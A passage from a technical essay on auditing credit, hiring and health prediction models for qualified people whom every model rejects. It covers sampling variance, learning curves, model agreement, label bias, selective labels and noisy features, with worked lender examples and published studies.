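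Bootstrap resamples are all drawn from the original sample, so if that sample is very unlucky, the results will still look convincing. The size of the resamples also matters. In a test on US census survey data, bootstrapped trees strongly disagreed on more predictions than trees trained on fresh samples, probably because the resamples were smaller (2,800 or 4,200 draws, compared with 7,000 records). To measure how variable the deployed model is, an auditor should use resamples as large as the model's training set.

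In the hospital study by Jain and colleagues, at least one bootstrapped model selected about half of the qualified patients whom a typical single model turned away. Sampling variance probably does not explain why the other half were rejected, though scarcity still accounts for many of those rejections. The study's ten training sets were overlapping selections from the same records, so a chance pattern in those records could have affected all ten sets.

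Sampling variance can also make a problem appear where none exists. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) bootstrapped models on the data sets that fairness researchers use most. Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups. When they combined 101 models and withheld predictions when the models disagreed too much, nearly all of these differences shrank to almost nothing. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending in the United States, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, far below what much earlier work had reported. Results were similar for mortgage records with more than half a million applications.

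An auditor who finds a gap between two groups' error rates in a single model should retrain the model many times before looking for a structural cause. But even when the error rates are equal, each group can contain qualified people whom every model rejects.

### Learning curves and their floor

A learning curve plots error against the number of training records. To draw one, an auditor trains models on random subsets of increasing size, tests them on records held back from training, and averages over many repeats. Chen and colleagues fit the curve

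error = αn^(−β) + δ

separately for each group. The first term shrinks as n grows, at a rate set by β. The intercept δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and it equals the noise plus any statistical bias that persists. The short-file formula above is a curve of this type with α = 0.21, β = 1 and δ = 0.21.

They tried this on the Adult census records, predicting who earns over $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the difference between women and men in false negative rates fell by 40 percent. They estimated that with unlimited data this difference would level off at about 0.04, and the difference in false positive rates at about 0.08. On the full data set, the differences were already 0.06 and 0.078. More records might remove a third of the first difference and none of the second, although the uncertainty in the false negative rates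 is larger than the expected improvement. For a model that predicted book ratings from review texts, by contrast, the results suggested that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could remove the gap.

These are averages over large groups, and a falling average can hide a subgroup whose results are getting worse. The false negative rate for the short-file applicants rises from 81 percent with 25 past cases to 100 percent with 10,000.

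The permanent error, δ, is difficult to estimate because, at the dataset sizes available in practice, the shrinking term usually accounts for most of the curve's shape. Suppose an auditor measures an error of 20 percent with 1,000 records and 13.2 percent with 10,000. A curve with δ = 0.10 and β = 0.5 passes through both points, and so does one with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.26. Between 1,000 and 10,000 records, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point, which is about one standard error if the test set has 10,000 people, so the data barely distinguish them. But at a million records, the first predicts an error of 10.3 percent and the second 7.4 percent.

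The curve may not have this form. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 24 types of model on 265 data sets. About 14 percent of the curves had a significant irregularity, either because error rose with more data at some point or because the gains didn't diminish steadily. The rate was 1.5 percent for decision trees and 5.3 percent for logistic regression, but 28 percent for a basic neural network. Some curves stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, so error that has leveled off may still fall with more data. Standard formulas fit the irregular curves much worse than the regular ones.

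*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes the slow power-law decline to some situations being much rarer than others, since a model learns the common ones first and the rare ones later. People with unusual records are among the rare cases, so the overall curve may look flat while a model is still learning about them. If there are enough people on the always-rejected list, this is a reason to fit a separate curve for them.

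Even a good estimate of δ combines statistical bias with noise. One way to separate them is to estimate δ again with a more flexible type of model. Noise is the same for both models, so if the flexible one levels off at a lower error, the simpler one was biased. If several very different types of model level off at the same error, noise is the likelier explanation.

Estimating noise directly is less reliable. Chen and colleagues note that no method is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without further assumptions about the data. They tried three methods on the income data. For men, a nearest-neighbour method put the irreducible error between 10 and 19 percent, while a method based on the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how much two distributions overlap, put it between 0.1 and 4 percent. All three methods gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so the comparison between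 groups may be more reliable than the estimates themselves.

### When bad luck counts as structural

If the tests show that more records won't help the short-file applicants, the remaining source of error is noise, and we still need to determine how much of it is chance.

If nothing a lender could learn at the time of application distinguishes the 700 from the 300, then each of the thousand had a 70 percent chance of repaying. The 700 are qualified only in hindsight, and their rejection is a matter of chance. Now suppose that rent records divide the group into 500 people who repay 90 percent of the time and 500 who repay half the time. With those records, the lender would approve the first 500 and earn 450 − 4 × 50 = 250 units. The 450 good borrowers among them had been rejected because the data lacked rent records, which is a structural error. The other 250 good borrowers are in the group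 where only half repay, and unless some further feature separates them from those who default, their rejection is better described as chance.

Squared error makes this improvement look small. Noise falls only from 0.21 to 0.17, although 64 percent of the qualified applicants now get loans. An auditor should judge a new feature by both the decisions it changes and the error it removes.

The boundary between structural error and chance depends on what information counts as obtainable. George and colleagues treat an outcome as random if the features don't fully determine it and "a reasonable amount of additional features" wouldn't either. What is reasonable depends on cost, privacy and the law, so two careful auditors could classify the same rejection differently. They should at least name the information they have in mind, because a claim that some unspecified feature would have identified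 these people can't be tested.

Luck can also affect the features. An applicant's file may show a payment he missed during a week in hospital. Adding more applicants won't correct his file, but a longer payment history would show how minor the lapse was. Under the definition used here, the short history is a structural fault in the features if the lender could have obtained the longer one. A patient who was healthy all year and then fell ill without warning is a different case, because no better record of the healthy year would have helped predict the illness.

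None of these tests detects label bias. If the lender's files listed some repaid loans as defaults, the learning curve would level off just as smoothly, but at the wrong value.

### Why agreement between models can't establish that they are right

Sampling variance shows up as disagreement between models, and several researchers use disagreement to decide which predictions to trust. Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models, trained by the same process on different samples, make the same decision about a person. If B models give B₀ rejections and B₁ approvals, the estimate is

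self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The agreement score ranges from about 0.5, when the models are evenly split, to 1, when they are unanimous. With 101 random forests (collections of decision trees) on COMPAS, about half the people scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the decision was close to a coin toss.

Withholding predictions with a self-consistency below 0.75 removed many mistakes. On Adult, the error rate was close to 40 percent among the people set aside and 8 percent among the rest, compared with 17 percent for a typical single model. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning sign, but most or all of the models agreed on the errors that remained among the rest. Cooper and colleagues note that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and still inaccurate.

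*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a similar measure, the conflict ratio, for a legal purpose. The paper interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of certain systems, including some used in hiring, to report how well those systems perform for specific persons as well as overall. The conflict ratio is the share of near-optimal models that disagree with the majority about a person. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the paper recommends human oversight when it is high.

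Both measures are easy to work out for the short-file applicants, if each model learns from a fresh sample.

| Past cases per sample | Models that approve | Self-consistency | Conflict ratio | Qualified people approved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 135 of 700 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.97 | 0.016 | 12 of 700 |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1.00 | 0 | 0 of 700 |

With 25 past cases, the 0.75 rule would withhold the decision, and a loan officer might ask for rent records. With 100 or more, the rejection would stand. The applicants therefore get a human review only when the lender has too few cases for the models to reject them reliably.

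The AI Act paper advises caution about a conflict ratio of zero, because a small set of models may miss some disagreement. In one test on COMPAS, about 500 retrained trees disagreed about 48 percent of people, while a complete list of more than 2 million near-optimal trees disagreed about 52 percent. So roughly one in thirteen of the people on whom the 500 trees agreed would have received a different decision from some tree on the full list. Training more models addresses that problem, but it doesn't help people whom every tree on the full list misclassifies.

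High agreement can even be a sign of shared mistakes. Singh and Castillo derive the minimum agreement that a set of models can have, given their average error. For a large set with error rate e, it is roughly

1 − 2e(1 − e)

which occurs when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. Their basic model for the Catalan prisons was wrong about 35 percent of the time on the test year, which implies a minimum of about 55 percent. The 78 models actually agreed 91 percent of the time. If each was wrong about 35 people in 100 and a pair disagreed about 9, then both models in a pair were wrong about roughly 30. In other words, when one model was wrong about someone, another was wrong about the same person 87 percent of the time.

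A measure based on scores keeps more information than one based on yes-or-no decisions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* averages the models' scores and takes the distance between that average and the cut-off, which is one half in the paper. This distance is the ensemble margin. The paper then subtracts the average change in the models' scores when the input changes slightly. With the lender's cut-off of 0.80, the short-file applicants have a margin of 0.10 however many records the lender has, so a rule that sent everyone with a margin below 0.15 to a loan officer would include them. The rule would miss a group of good borrowers whom every model scored at 0.30.

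The paper tested its measure on a language model, BERT, that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The cut-off for human review allowed the share of cases referred to exceed the model's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. A single model failed to refer about 40 percent of its errors, an ensemble of three about 25 percent, and an ensemble of 100 about 15 percent. Adding models removed much of the risk of relying on any one of them. The errors that the ensemble of 100 still failed to refer were those on which its average score was both confident and stable.

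## Checking whether past decisions distorted the recorded outcomes

The first two checks rely on the recorded outcomes being accurate and complete, so they miss two problems that past decisions can cause. The records may be wrong about how people did, which is label bias. They may also lack outcomes for people whom an earlier decision-maker rejected.

### Repaid loans recorded as defaults

Suppose that 850 of the lender's 1,000 short-file applicants would repay, instead of 700, but the lender's records wrongly list 150 of every 850 repaid loans in this group as defaults. Past borrowers with short files then appear to have repaid 70 percent of the time, so every well-fitted model predicts a 0.70 chance of repayment and rejects the whole group, as before. This time the rejections also hurt the lender, since approving all 1,000 would earn 850 − 4 × 150 = 250 units.

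A test on held-out records won't reveal the mistake, since the model predicts 70 percent and the records show 70 percent. The count of always-rejected people is also too low, because it includes 700 qualified people from this group but leaves out the other 150, who are recorded as defaulters. An auditor who suspects label bias should therefore look at everyone the models reject, including people with a bad recorded outcome.

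Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign of distorted outcomes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped positive outcomes to negative in one disadvantaged group's records and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and on negative cases. Flipping a fifth of these positive outcomes, slightly more than the lender's 18 percent, changed balanced accuracy by at most about one percentage point in the Adult income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. For a logistic regression on the income data, with women as the disadvantaged group, even flipping all of them lowered it only from 0.77 to 0.73.

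The harm from these errors depends on whether they affect all applicants equally. If the same share f of everyone's repaid loans were recorded as defaults, a person with a true repayment rate of p would get a score of p(1 − f). Applicants would keep the same order, so a programme that takes the top k people would choose the same ones. A lender that uses a threshold could correct its decisions by lowering it from 0.80 to 0.80(1 − f), or about 0.66. But if only short-file records contain the errors, no single threshold works, because a short-file applicant with a true rate of 0.85 gets the same score as someone else with a true rate of 0.70.

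### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case of label bias is the hospital programme whose data Jain and colleagues later used. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on a commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get to see together. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

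At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

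The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor access to transport, demands from jobs and child care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will rate Black patients as needing less care than White patients who are just as sick.

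To find out how much the choice of label mattered, they trained three models on the same features in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
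| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Only the label differed, so the label explains why the Black share nearly doubled. An auditor choosing among a thousand accurate cost models would still end up with one that predicts the wrong target.

The study's more often quoted figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps were based on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7 percent figure is therefore a better guide to what a new label can achieve with the same features.

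The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

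### Comparing people with equal scores

The test behind these findings works for any risk model. Write R for the score and H for an independent measure of whether someone is qualified. If the score carries all the information about H that group membership does, then people with equal scores should have equal H on average, whichever group they belong to:

average of H, given R and group 0 = average of H, given R and group 1

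A gap shows that the score underrates one group, but the cause could be the label or the features. Repeating the comparison with the recorded outcome in place of H helps to tell which. If people in different groups with equal scores also have equal recorded outcomes, as they roughly did for cost, the model predicts the label well and the label is the problem. If their recorded outcomes differ too, the problem is the features or the model's fit, though the label may also be wrong.

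For the lender, H could come from bank statements. An auditor would use them to check repayment in two samples, one of short-file loans and one of other loans, all with a predicted repayment rate of 0.70. If the statements show that 85 percent of the short-file loans and 70 percent of the others were repaid, the short-file records are wrong. A gap of 15 points is about 2.6 standard errors with 100 loans in each sample and about 3.7 with 200, so a few hundred files would be enough. The auditor should also compare each sample's repayment rate with the predicted 0.70, because an error that affected both groups equally would leave no gap.

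The independent measure must not have the same distortion as the recorded outcome. A count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed conditions, so it misses more illness among people who see doctors less often. If unequal access to care lowers Black patients' recorded illnesses as well as their costs, the true gap in chronic illnesses is larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. Laboratory tests are less exposed to this problem because they measure how severe an illness is, but they still require a visit. The past decision can also change the outcome. Patients in the programme might have become healthier because of it, and Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large effect.

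A newer approach tries to screen labels before anyone builds the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses the same hospital records to measure how readily a model learns each group's data. Among patients with the highest predicted costs, this metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic illness instead, the difference was not statistically significant. Among patients with lower scores, however, all the racial differences remained significant. Those are the patients a programme leaves out, so the metric may be better at choosing a label than at finding the people every model misses.

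### When an added feature makes the score worse

More information normally makes predictions better, or at least no worse. With a biased label this can fail. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, explains why with a small model of crime and arrest. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in two successive periods, and A₀ and A₁ are arrests in those periods:

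B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise in B₀ and B₁ has a covariance of δ, because people who offended before are more likely to offend again. Developers want to predict behaviour, B₁, but the records contain only arrests, A₁, so they train on those.

This example uses the paper's values of α = γ = δ = 0.4 and sets β to 0, so that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. The paper's formulas then give 0.22A₀ as the best prediction of future arrests from past arrests alone, and 0.08A₀ + 0.37Z as the best prediction when neighbourhood is added. Predicting the average for everyone would give a mean squared error of 1.00.

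| Features | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes its predictions of behaviour worse than using no model at all. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to be arrested that many times. That person is therefore slightly less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested, so adding neighbourhood raises their score.

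An auditor searching for near-optimal models, who measures error on arrests with a tolerance of 0.01, would reject the model without neighbourhood because its error is 0.11 higher. The remaining models all rely on neighbourhood, and they all overestimate the risk of people from heavily policed areas. A biased label can therefore create a flaw that the remaining models share and also exclude the models that don't have it.

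The paper's rule is to leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlations with the stand-in and with the true outcome have opposite signs. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. When a single feature enters the prediction linearly and its covariance with the stand-in is positive, the paper's theorem implies that leaving it out helps whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the stand-in. In the arrest model, the two covariances have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09, but leaving neighbourhood out helps until β reaches about 0.38. At that point, neighbourhood affects behaviour about as strongly as policing directly affects arrests.

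The biased records aren't enough to calculate the covariance with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people, or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. They ran simulations using data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. A model without location predicted simulated offending better than one with it when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. It predicted worse when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data can't be used to determine which assumption is true.

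The hospital data included patients' illnesses, so the cost models' selections could be checked against them. One model used 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and another used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. A hospital that can't change its label could therefore still do better by removing features. But the paper proves that extra information helps as usual when the label's errors are random and unrelated to any feature.

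### People who never got the chance

Many records contain no outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bank does not observe whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A test on the bank's records therefore measures accuracy only for the people it accepted. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients get the test that would settle whether they have a disease.

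When a lender wrongly rejects a group, the error can persist indefinitely because the lender makes no more loans to that group and records no more outcomes. With only 25 past cases, about 16 percent of lenders would by chance reject the earlier group that repays 85 percent of the time. Wrongly approving a group would lose them money and reveal the mistake, but after a wrongful rejection their estimate never changes. The error starts as sampling variance and becomes structural, because a lender can collect millions more records without adding any from this group.

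The people affected also disappear from the count of always-rejected people, which can include only those whom someone approved in the past.

Missing outcomes can also make a group look too good. In the earlier short-file group, rent records would separate 500 people who repay 90 percent of the time from 500 who repay half the time. If loan officers ask to see rent receipts, lend only to the first 500 and never enter the receipts in the database, the database will show a 90 percent repayment rate for short files. A model trained on that data will approve all 1,000 applicants, and the lender will lose 500 units.

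*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes the same mechanism in models that predict acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Doctors decide whom to test partly on information that the electrocardiogram doesn't contain. Some patients with a normal electrocardiogram get tested because something else worried the doctor, and some of them turn out to be ill. Patients with normal electrocardiograms therefore have a higher rate of disease among those tested than among patients in general.

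### When discrimination makes a group look better

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on a prejudiced lender's records can favor the group the lender was prejudiced against.

Suppose there are two groups of short-file applicants, A and B. In each group, a third of the applicants have a 95 percent chance of repaying, a third have 85 percent and a third have 50 percent. Loan officers can use rent receipts to tell these applicants apart, but the database records only the short file and the group. The officers lend to members of A who have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, but require at least 90 percent for members of B. A model trained on the resulting records learns different things depending on its target.

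| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, among approved applicants | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Approval by an officer | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Approved and repaid, counting every rejected applicant as 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

With the first target, the model favours B, because only B's strongest applicants got loans. The harsher the officers were to B, the better B's record looks. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. With the other two targets, the missing outcomes become label bias, and the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. Both targets are in common use. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring models often learn from past hiring decisions, and that some medical models treat untested patients as healthy.

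Bias reversal depends on several conditions:

- The model trains only on people with an observed outcome.
- The decision-maker holds one group to a stricter standard than others with the same prospects. Discrimination based on stereotypes, or on less accurate judgements about one group, may have different effects.
- The decision-maker has useful information that the data lack. Otherwise approved and rejected people with the same features would do equally well, and the discrimination would leave the model's predictions unchanged.
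- The recorded outcomes are correct.
- The model knows each person's group or can infer it from other features. If it can't, the effect may go in either direction.
- The decision-maker approved at least some people with the features in question.

The last condition excludes the people most likely to be in a shared blind spot. If every officer rejected everyone in B with a short file, the records contain no successes among them, so the theorem does not apply.

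Even when the conditions hold, the favoured group's score is inaccurate. The true repayment rate is about 0.77 in both groups, so B's score of 0.95 is further from the true rate than A's score of 0.90.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea with New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, including over 350,000 searches. Prejudiced officers search more Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, which produces more data on them but a lower rate of contraband finds. A model trained on search results therefore rates Black pedestrians as less likely to carry contraband. The researchers hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and simulated increasingly biased search decisions. As the bias grew, models predicting contraband among those searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while models predicting either of the other targets placed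 more there. Because the researchers imposed the bias themselves, the exercise confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but not that real police records contain such a reversal.

### Estimating the outcomes that are missing

An auditor has several ways to estimate how rejected people would have done. The example of the officers who checked rent receipts shows how these methods differ. The officers approved 500 of 1,000 short-file applicants, and 450 of those approved repaid. The auditor doesn't know that the true repayment rate for all 1,000 is 0.70.

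| Method | Main assumption | Estimated repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate from approved applicants | Rejected applicants with the same features would do equally well | 0.90 |
| Bounds with no restriction | None | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Bounds with a restriction | Rejected applicants would repay at most 20 points less often, and no more often | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Compare lenient and strict officers | Officers get similar applicants and offer the same terms | 0.65 to 0.75 |
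| Trial loans to 100 rejected applicants | The lender picks them at random | about 0.65 to 0.75 |

**Extrapolation**, the first method, fits a model to the approved applicants and uses it to predict outcomes for everyone else. It fails here because the officers knew something that wasn't recorded in the database. Several recent papers refine the method but don't remove this weakness. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines extrapolation with reweighting, which gives more weight to approved people who resemble the rejected ones. The combined estimate is right if either part is right, provided that the recorded features capture everything relevant to selection. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in predicted outcomes for the rejected and warns that a fairness measure computed only on accepted people can look good simply because the model accepts similar people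 from each group.

Without assumptions about the 500 rejected applicants, the repayment rate could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, because all of them might have defaulted or all might have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how much average outcomes can differ between rejected and approved people with the same features. It advises researchers to report the range and justify the limit from knowledge of the field. In the table, the rejected applicants would have repaid 40 points less often than the approved ones, so an auditor who allows a difference of only 20 gets a range that excludes the true rate and suggests approving everyone. Reporting the difference at which the conclusion changes, here exactly 20 points, is safer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*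 (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. If the humans saw more than the records contain, it gives a range, and a single answer requires stronger assumptions.

**Differences in leniency.** Suppose a second officer approves 900 of a similar batch of 1,000 applicants, and 650 repay. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the group's repayment rate is between 0.65 and 0.75. If this officer would approve everyone the strict officer would, the 400 extra approvals produced 200 extra repayments, so the applicants whom only the second officer would approve repay half the time. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this approach and derives bounds for cases where differences in leniency don't determine the answer. Studies of bail have used the approach because courts often assign judges almost at random. It fails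 if managers send the harder cases to particular officers, or if lenient officers also offer cheaper loans that are easier to repay.

The same paper mentions earlier proposals to fill in missing outcomes from cases where decision-makers consistently agree. This is dangerous when the decision-makers share a blind spot. If every officer rejects short files out of habit, treating their agreement as evidence would fill gaps in the records with outcomes based on that habit.

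When no decision-maker's choice reveals the outcome, experts can sometimes estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers cases where treatment decisions left neurological patients' potential for recovery unknown. It evaluates models against recorded outcomes when these are certain, and otherwise against clinicians' judgements of what would have happened. This assumes the clinicians don't share the mistaken belief under investigation.

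### Near-optimal models with missing outcomes

The count of always-rejected people can also use estimated outcomes. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) provide most of the method needed for this in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. They search all models whose error is within a tolerance of an existing model's for the largest and smallest disparity between groups.

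To handle missing outcomes, they first estimate μ(x), the average outcome of approved people with features x. One version of their method uses μ(x) only for rejected people and keeps the recorded outcomes of the rest. The other uses it for everyone, which smooths out luck in individual cases. If μ(x) is the chance that someone is qualified and f(x) is the score, the average score of qualified people in a group is

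average of f(x)μ(x) over the group / average of μ(x) over the group

Each person counts in proportion to their chance of being qualified. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how many qualified people are always rejected, by adding up μ(x) over everyone whom all the models reject. The lender's thousand applicants, each with a μ(x) of 0.70, would add 700 to the total.

Coston and colleagues tested the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had outcomes only for the 44.9 percent that ended in a loan. To check their results, they replaced the real funding decisions and defaults with simulated ones based on the recorded features. Tests on funded applicants alone understated the disparity between disadvantaged and other regions for every method, and overstated the accuracy of models trained only on funded applicants. Their own models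 reduced the disparity among all applicants with little or no loss of accuracy. But the simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded features, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work at a bank whose staff also use information they don't record.

Coston and colleagues also searched for models as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool that gave the reoffending data set its name. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, COMPAS gave Black defendants an average score 0.174 higher than it gave White defendants. The gap ranged from 0.044 to 0.117 for logistic regressions that used age and prior offences and had an error within 1 percent of COMPAS's. The choice of model could shrink the gap considerably, but none of these models removed it. The remaining gap may partly reflect faults in the data, since the records omit defendants who stayed in jail and Coston and colleagues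 did not correct for that.

Their method requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If past decision-makers never approved anyone with certain features, that requirement fails, and μ(x) for those people is a guess based on people unlike them. Comparing officers doesn't help if they all rejected these applicants. Trial approvals do help, because they produce the missing outcomes. In the rent-receipt example, lending to 100 of the rejected applicants would cost the lender about 150 units if half of them repaid, but would earn about 25 if 85 percent did.

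## Checking whether the features can identify qualified people

A model can separate qualified people from unqualified ones only if their features differ. Once an auditor has confirmed that the recorded outcomes are sound, they can check how well the features distinguish qualified from unqualified people among those every model rejects, and whether another obtainable feature would distinguish them better.

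### How weak features pull people towards the average

Suppose an employer wants people who would score at least 80 in their first-year review, and gives every candidate a short test. A test score equals the candidate's true performance plus random error. It is a noisy signal, and the best estimate of performance combines it with the average for similar candidates:

estimate = reliability × signal + (1 − reliability) × group mean

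Reliability is the variance of true performance divided by the variance of the test scores. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

Say the group's average performance is 70. A candidate who would perform at 85 and scores 85 on the test gets an estimate of 83.5 if the test's reliability is 0.9, but only 77.5 if it is 0.5. In the second case the employer rejects her, and she would have needed 90 on the test to be accepted.

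Using the raw test score would help her but make the predictions less accurate, because very high scores are usually partly due to luck. If true performance has a standard deviation of 10 and the reliability is 0.5, the mean squared error is 100 for raw scores and 50 for the formula's estimates. Any model close to the best one will therefore make roughly the same adjustment and reject her too.

The table shows the share of qualified candidates the employer hires, assuming that performance and test errors both follow a bell curve. In the last column, the employer needs a performance of only 60.

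| Reliability | Standard of 80 | Standard of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 97% |

Weak features severely harm qualified people when the standard is 80, which is above the group's average. They do almost no harm when the standard is 60, because estimates are pulled towards an average that is now above the standard. For example, a candidate who would perform at 62 gets an average estimate of 66 when the reliability is 0.5. A better test doesn't always help qualified people. At this standard, raising the reliability from 0.25 to 0.50 slightly reduces the share of them who are hired.

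The lender's thousand short-file applicants are the extreme case because their features don't distinguish them from one another at all, so each gets the group's average of 0.70. If that average were 0.85, the lender would approve everyone, and extra information could only take loans away. Suppose a new feature split such a group into 500 people who repay 95 percent of the time and 500 who repay 75 percent of the time. The lender would stop lending to the second 500 and its profit would rise from 250 units to 375, but 375 people who would have repaid would lose their loans. Comparing a group's average with the threshold can therefore prevent a false promise that more data will help.

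### Groups with different averages

Now suppose there are two groups of candidates, with average performances of 80 and 70, and the test is equally reliable for both. With a reliability of 0.5, candidates who would perform at 85 get an average estimate of 82.5 if they belong to the first group and 77.5 if they belong to the second. In general the gap between equally able people is

(1 − reliability) × difference between the group means

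*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* finds that at age 30, White people's average credit score is 97 points higher than Black people's. If those averages were right for both groups and the scores had a reliability of 0.9, the scores of equally creditworthy White and Black applicants would differ by about 10 points on average.

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that hiding group membership from the model doesn't remove this gap. For example, if income explains why one group repays less often, a model that uses income will pull that group's predictions towards a lower average without knowing who belongs to it. The model is then more likely to reject qualified members of that group than qualified members of the other, an effect Reich calls the disparate impact of uncertainty.

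What would it take to avoid it? For any group, the share of qualified people who are selected can be written as

share of selections that are correct × (selection rate / qualification rate)

Suppose 40 percent of one group and 60 percent of another are qualified, and a lender selects exactly those percentages. If 75 percent of its selections are correct in the first group and 85 percent in the second, it finds 75 percent of the first group's qualified people and 85 percent of the second's. To close the gap it has to select more people from the first group or get more of its selections right. Reich's theorem makes this general. Unless a decision-maker gives the lower-average group more than its share of the qualified places, it must predict that group's outcomes more accurately than the other's. The proof makes no assumption about how the decisions are reached. (It is a close relative of the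 result by Chen and colleagues that groups with unequal noise generally get unequal errors.)

*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) makes a similar point about universities. A university can change how many students it admits from each group by setting different admission thresholds, but it still can't tell which students are strong in the group it measures less well.

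Reich compared separate thresholds with richer data using a US household survey, with paying rent, mortgage and utilities in every month of 2014 as the outcome. The basic model used only assets, debt and income. At every threshold, it identified a smaller share of the reliable payers with no more than a high-school education than of the other reliable payers. Using separate thresholds to equalize the two shares raised the less educated group's share and lowered the other group's. Adding much richer data about the less educated group raised its share, usually by more than separate thresholds did, and left the other group's almost unchanged. With the richer data, the simulated lender also earned more profit, because it made more good loans and about as many bad ones.

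This is encouraging, but the richer data included food security, family structure and participation in social programmes, some of which a real lender may not be allowed to use. The profit figure also leaves out the cost of collecting the data. The gains were smaller when the lender's threshold was well below the average, as the employer example suggests.

### Measuring predictive power in credit files

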